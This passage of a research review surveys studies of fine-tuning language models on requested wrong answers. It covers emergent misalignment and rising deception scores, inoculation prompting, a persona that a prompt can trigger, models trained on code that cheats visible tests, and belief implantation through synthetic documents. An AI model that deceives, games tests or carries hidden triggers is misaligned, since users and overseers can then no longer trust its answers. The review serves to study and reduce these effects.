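$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

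The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including one of wrong maths. After training on that dataset, the models' average share of misaligned replies to the usual eight questions was zero, but their average deception score was 0.31. If a model deceived on 60 percent of items beforehand, a score of 0.31 would mean 72 percent afterwards. The usual questions can therefore miss deception, the effect that matters most for instructed wrong answers. Part of the increase may come from lost knowledge, because the test judges deception against reference answers or known facts. The score is also harder to interpret because the test excludes incoherent replies, and one model's share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 percentage points.

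### Which models are vulnerable

Larger models don't seem to be less vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the Shanghai report found large effects in a model with 235 billion. A model's family and version matter more. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* notes that among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming.

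The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least. Gemma-4-31B's average score over all eight kinds of misbehaviour was only 0.079, but its deception score was 0.425. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, averaging 0.001. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small add-ons to parts of a network, reached too little of this model's unusual architecture. They also used a learning rate of 0.00001. *Knowingly Wrong* used a rate five times as high on Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly earlier model of the same size, and training on the most extreme maths answers severely misaligned it. Weak training might therefore explain the null result as well as real resistance would.

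## Does it matter that the falsehood was requested, or that it was penalised?

The request matters only if it stays in the training prompt, where it can change what a model learns from a false answer. Preference pipelines usually delete it. The penalty always matters, because it reverses the direction of training. These two choices give four cases:

| | Request deleted | Request kept |
|---|---|---|
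| Training towards the false answer | Most emergent misalignment experiments, and probably the PNS writer | Inoculation prompting, and the sneaky prover in OpenAI's game |
| Training away from the false answer | The usual preference pair | A pair that would penalise the model for following instructions |

Almost all the experiments that included requests for bad answers trained models to imitate those answers. They therefore give direct evidence about models trained to write falsehoods, but only indirect evidence about training on ordinary preference pairs.

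### Asking for the bad trait during training

In October 2025, two groups published the same technique, inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning a model on data that show a bad trait, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction to show that trait. After training, when prompts don't include the instruction, the model shows the trait much less than if it had trained on the unaltered data.

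Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this with solutions to maths problems written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. To inoculate Qwen2.5-7B against Spanish, they trained it on these solutions under the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish." When they replaced that prompt with one asking for concise answers, 75 percent of the model's replies were in capitalised English, although the training data contained no such answers. When they inoculated against capitals instead, 96 percent of replies were in ordinary Spanish. The results depended on the test prompt, however, and with a plain "helpful assistant" prompt the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalised English only 35 percent of the time.

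The researchers' explanation is that imitation changes a model most where it had given the text a low probability. An instruction to use Spanish already makes Spanish likely, so training on the Spanish answer does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Capital letters are still unlikely, so the model learns to use them. One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught Qwen that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish, which made German likely under the prompt "You are Alice." They then trained it on German answers under that prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first step, the same training made it speak German as Bob.

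Tan and colleagues also tried to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which almost eliminated its misaligned replies to unrelated questions. But the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on false answers under an instruction that mentions only malice might prevent broad bad behaviour but still leave the model giving false answers. It seems safer to ask for the falsehood itself. A prompt telling the model that its code often has a subtle error was also effective against misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention the error was not.

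Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, examined whether a model could still learn something useful from the flawed data. They used four kinds:

- code that passes one visible test by returning the expected value
- restaurant ratings that depend misleadingly on whether a review mentions ambiance
- maths answers that always agree with the user
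- toxic but persuasive replies to Reddit posts

In the coding experiment, Qwen2-7B trained only on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions tested, it solved more problems properly than before training, presumably because it still learned from the cheating solutions how to write correct syntax and follow instructions.

Small changes in wording can matter. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The best predictor of an instruction's success that Wichers and colleagues found was how strongly it brings out the bad trait before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had not been trained to follow instructions and ignored all of them. By this measure, asking for a wrong answer should work well with a capable model,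 because it will usually comply.

### How much carries over to ordinary prompts

Wichers and colleagues also propose a simple mathematical model. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The context is either the bare prompt, $C_0$, or the prompt with the request, $C_s$. Call the model before training $M_0$ and the model after training $M'$. The factor $k$ compares the change that training causes in the two contexts:

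$$k = \frac{T(M',C_0)-T(M_0,C_0)}{T(M',C_s)-T(M_0,C_s)}.$$

If $k$ is 1, the whole change carries over to the bare prompt. If it is 0, none of it does. Now assume that training succeeds completely, so that under the request the model shows the trait at the same level $T^*$ as the training data. Then

$$T(M',C_0) = T(M_0,C_0) + k\,\big(T^* - T(M_0,C_s)\big).$$

Suppose a model answers falsely 2 percent of the time on bare prompts and 90 percent of the time on request, and every training answer is false. Training with the request in place can raise the rate under the request by at most 10 points. If all of that increase carries over to bare prompts ($k = 1$), the rate there rises to 12 percent, and if half does ($k = 0.5$), it rises to 7 percent. Training on the same data without the request could raise the rate on bare prompts to 100 percent.

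Under the formula, a bad trait becomes rarer than it was before training if the request brings out more of it than the training data contain, because the term in brackets is then negative. Wichers and colleagues saw one such case when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers with a chosen pair of traits, such as playfulness and brevity. They measured eight traits after each of four training runs, and across these 32 comparisons $k$ was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

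When the training answers in these experiments were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Asking for confident falsehoods might likewise affect how much confidence the model learns to express.

The formula implies that inoculation can work for two reasons. The request may already bring out nearly all of the trait, which leaves little to learn. Or $k$ may be small, so that the model learns the trait but shows it mainly when the request is present. The second kind of success is fragile, because a user's prompt may resemble the request and could then bring out the trait.

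### The trait can return with the request

Dubiński and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same formatting instruction as those 90 answers. Of ten models inoculated with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven gave the name in at most 1 percent of replies when the prompt was absent, but the rate was close to 100 percent when it was present. GPT-4.1 presumably doesn't call itself Hitler just because someone asks for an unexpected character, so training must have changed the model greatly with the prompt and hardly at all without it, which means that $k$ in the formula was close to zero.

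The prompts that bring a trait back can be hard to predict. Some of these models also called themselves Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the prompt "You write secure code" brought out misalignment in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation earlier in training, using prompts that contain a made-up quarantine token. Every cue tested increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did too.

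The most relevant test for a model that writes wrong answers is Dubiński and colleagues' Obvious Lies. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to handle every other input truthfully and helpfully. Then they trained it on 6,000 of its own false answers with that instruction still in the prompt. A model learns almost nothing from imitating its own typical output, so they made the training data differ slightly from that output by removing every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". They also removed refusals, correct answers and answers with hints that the error was deliberate.

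The trained model gave no misaligned replies to the standard questions when a prompt asked for right answers to trivia, or when one asked for obvious answers. Under the original instruction, 11.6 percent of its replies were misaligned, even though the questions weren't trivia and the instruction asked for truthful, helpful replies to everything else. Under the same instruction, the rate was 21.6 percent for a second copy, trained on false answers written by Qwen3-32B, so training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. The standard questions test for malice, so the results don't show how often the models would lie about trivia without the instruction.

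Including the writer's reasoning in the training data seems to reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think before giving false answers, then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. Under the original instruction, 3.1 percent of DeepSeek's replies were misaligned, compared with 6.3 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, and 18.4 percent in an earlier run without either. The reasoning may help because it gives an innocent explanation for each false answer, such as that the user wants one.

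*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct remedy, which is to restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to respond as it would without the prompt. If the model has to write falsehoods on request, a developer would need to limit this training to unrelated questions, or it would remove that ability along with the side effect.

### Which writers of wrong answers keep the request

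An ordinary preference pipeline removes the request for a wrong answer before training, so inoculation can't work, because it depends on the request being in the training prompt. The question matters more for a model dedicated to writing wrong answers, because training rewards that model for being wrong.

Inoculation does not seem to protect the PNS writer. It probably trained under the ordinary maths prompt that Di and colleagues list. If so, it learned to give wrong answers in the role of a helpful assistant, whereas the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues trained with an explicit request for them.

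Adding a request to the PNS prompt would be easy, and there is some reason to expect it to work with reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues discuss a 2025 Anthropic result in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in a realistic reinforcement learning setting. The bad behaviour was cheating on coding tasks, and the model saw the same prompt when writing its answers as when training on them. A variant that inserted the request only after the model had written its answers, then trained the model to imitate the edited records, still produced misalignment. None of these tests included the request, so they don't show how the models would behave with it.

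Keeping the request has a drawback if the writer shares weights with a model the public uses. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to behave badly when explicitly asked to. They also saw preliminary signs that longer training can weaken the protection, perhaps because the model gradually stops treating the request as an explanation for the bad answers. Using a separate writer only to produce data avoids the first problem.

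### Passwords that a model had learned only to avoid

Penalising a falsehood makes a model less likely to state it under the training prompt, but the model may still store information from it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether that information can reappear elsewhere. He worried, for example, that developers who train a model not to exploit a security flaw it has found might also teach it exactly what the flaw is.

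He used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens, each token drawn from a set of 26. The model had to learn to avoid 2,560 of these passwords, each of which appeared 60 times in training. Training had three phases:

1. Teach the model to write random passwords after the word "regular", so that it knows the format and gives each token a probability of about 1 in 26.
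2. Use DPO to make it prefer fresh random passwords to the 2,560 forbidden ones, again after "regular". To do this, the model has to memorise the forbidden passwords.
3. Train it to write 95 percent of the forbidden passwords after a different word, "reverse", while continuing the earlier training after "regular".

The model was never trained to imitate the other 5 percent, 128 passwords. Yet after "reverse", it gave them a probability 13 percent above chance (geometric mean over eight runs). It had apparently learned that "reverse" calls for passwords it should otherwise avoid, and applied this general rule to passwords that had appeared only as rejected answers.

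The effect was real but tiny. On average, the probability of each token was 13 percent above chance, or about 4.3 percent instead of 3.8. Over 16 tokens, this makes a complete password about seven times as likely as by chance, but the probability is still only about one in $6 \times 10^{21}$. Roger took the 13 percent figure from the point in the third phase when the passwords were most likely, although new random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance.

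The effect appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the forbidden passwords were missing from the "reverse" training. It also required both the two prefixes and freezing half of the network's layers during the second phase. Roger's description of the method says he froze the second half, but one sentence of his results says the first half. Freezing the later layers would force the model to store the passwords in earlier layers, and the later layers could then use them for a different purpose. Without freezing, the model might learn to block the passwords at the output, which would make them hard to use in another context.

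This shows that a model can learn information from rejected text and use it under another prompt. But the third phase explicitly trained the model to write other forbidden passwords, so the result doesn't show that DPO alone makes a model repeat what it has learned to reject. A wrong answer that the model wrote itself is also less worrying than a password, because it contains little that the model couldn't already produce. Roger's concern applies more to rejected answers that come from a stronger model or contain real secrets.

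A pipeline could still recreate something like his conditions if it trained the same weights to avoid falsehoods on bare prompts and to write them on request. The bare prompt would correspond to "regular" and the request to "reverse". Learning to write some falsehoods on request might make it slightly easier for the model to produce, on request, others that it had only learned to avoid. No one seems to have tested this with answers in ordinary language.

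### Text that carries a warning

Developers could also label a falsehood with a written note that the text is untrue. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether such notes stop a model from absorbing false claims. They generated articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where a false claim is true, then trained a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered questions as though the claim were true, applied it in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

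The method often worked, especially for plausible claims. The researchers then began every document with a sentence warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were untrue. These warnings weakened belief only in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. They made little or no difference for subtler ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repaired itself with methane from the air. When asked directly, the models could easily tell from the warning that a document was false, but they still absorbed its contents in training.

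An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations whose system prompt presented the claims as false and told the model to act as if they were true. After training, the model did not believe the claims when tested without that prompt. A warning alone still failed to protect against plausible falsehoods, even in conversations. With documents, the instruction to pretend substantially reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

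Slocum and colleagues suggest that pretending directs the changes into a part of the model that handles roleplay. A simpler factor may also contribute. The system prompt contained the false story, so the model could copy from it instead of memorising it. Copying can't fully explain the result, though, because the longer warning also summarised the story and had little effect.

A label such as "the following answer is incorrect" may therefore offer little protection to a developer who trains a writer to imitate false answers. Warnings failed for plausible errors, which are also the most useful ones for training. An explicit request to give a false answer is closer to the instruction to pretend. Neither result applies directly to a preference pair, where only the penalty marks the rejected text as false and the model never learns to predict that text.

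### Two hypotheses about honesty

Preference training against self-written falsehoods could, in principle, make a model a better liar. To write useful rejected answers, the model has to know the truth and depart from it convincingly. Training may then improve its ability to tell true answers from false ones, and it could use that ability to deceive when something in the prompt calls for it. Roger's experiment shows that a model can use knowledge gained from rejected text for a different purpose under a different prompt. The Obvious Lies results also show that a request for harmless falsehoods can bring out worse behaviour than requested.

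The usual pipeline, however, does not reward a model for lying well, so the skill would have to improve as a by-product. It could also get worse, because the penalty's effect may carry over from the bare prompt to the request, the reverse of the direction that $k$ describes. If it carries over fully, the model also becomes worse at lying when asked, and a pipeline that generates new falsehoods in every round would gradually run out of good ones.

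The more optimistic hypothesis is that the model learns to produce falsehoods only on explicit request and becomes more truthful otherwise. Preference training favours truthful answers when the prompt doesn't include the request, and inoculation shows that models can largely confine a trait to one kind of instruction. But the usual training record omits the request, so the model cannot learn from it that a request makes falsehood acceptable. The training can only discourage falsehood where there is no request, and it may have little to discourage if the model would hardly ever have told the lie anyway.

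Both hypotheses could be true, since a model could become more truthful by default and also more skilled at lying on request. None of these studies measured a model's honesty before and after preference training against falsehoods it had written. The closest evidence is SeaPO's rise in TruthfulQA scores, which fits the optimistic hypothesis. But TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model states what it believes when it has a reason to lie, and training on ordinary preference pairs, with no requested falsehoods, has also raised TruthfulQA scores.

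A direct test would use DPO to train two copies of one model on the same questions and chosen answers. The rejected answers would be instructed wrong answers for the first copy and sampled mistakes for the second. Researchers could use a test such as MASK to measure each copy's honesty before and after training, both on ordinary prompts and under instructions that resemble the original request. They would also ask both copies for deliberate falsehoods and measure how often an independent checker accepted them. If training on instructed wrong answers makes a model better at lying on request, the checker should accept more of the first copy's falsehoods after training. If it teaches the model to lie only when explicitly asked, the first copy should become more honest on ordinary prompts and stay honest under instructions that resemble the request but don't ask for a lie.
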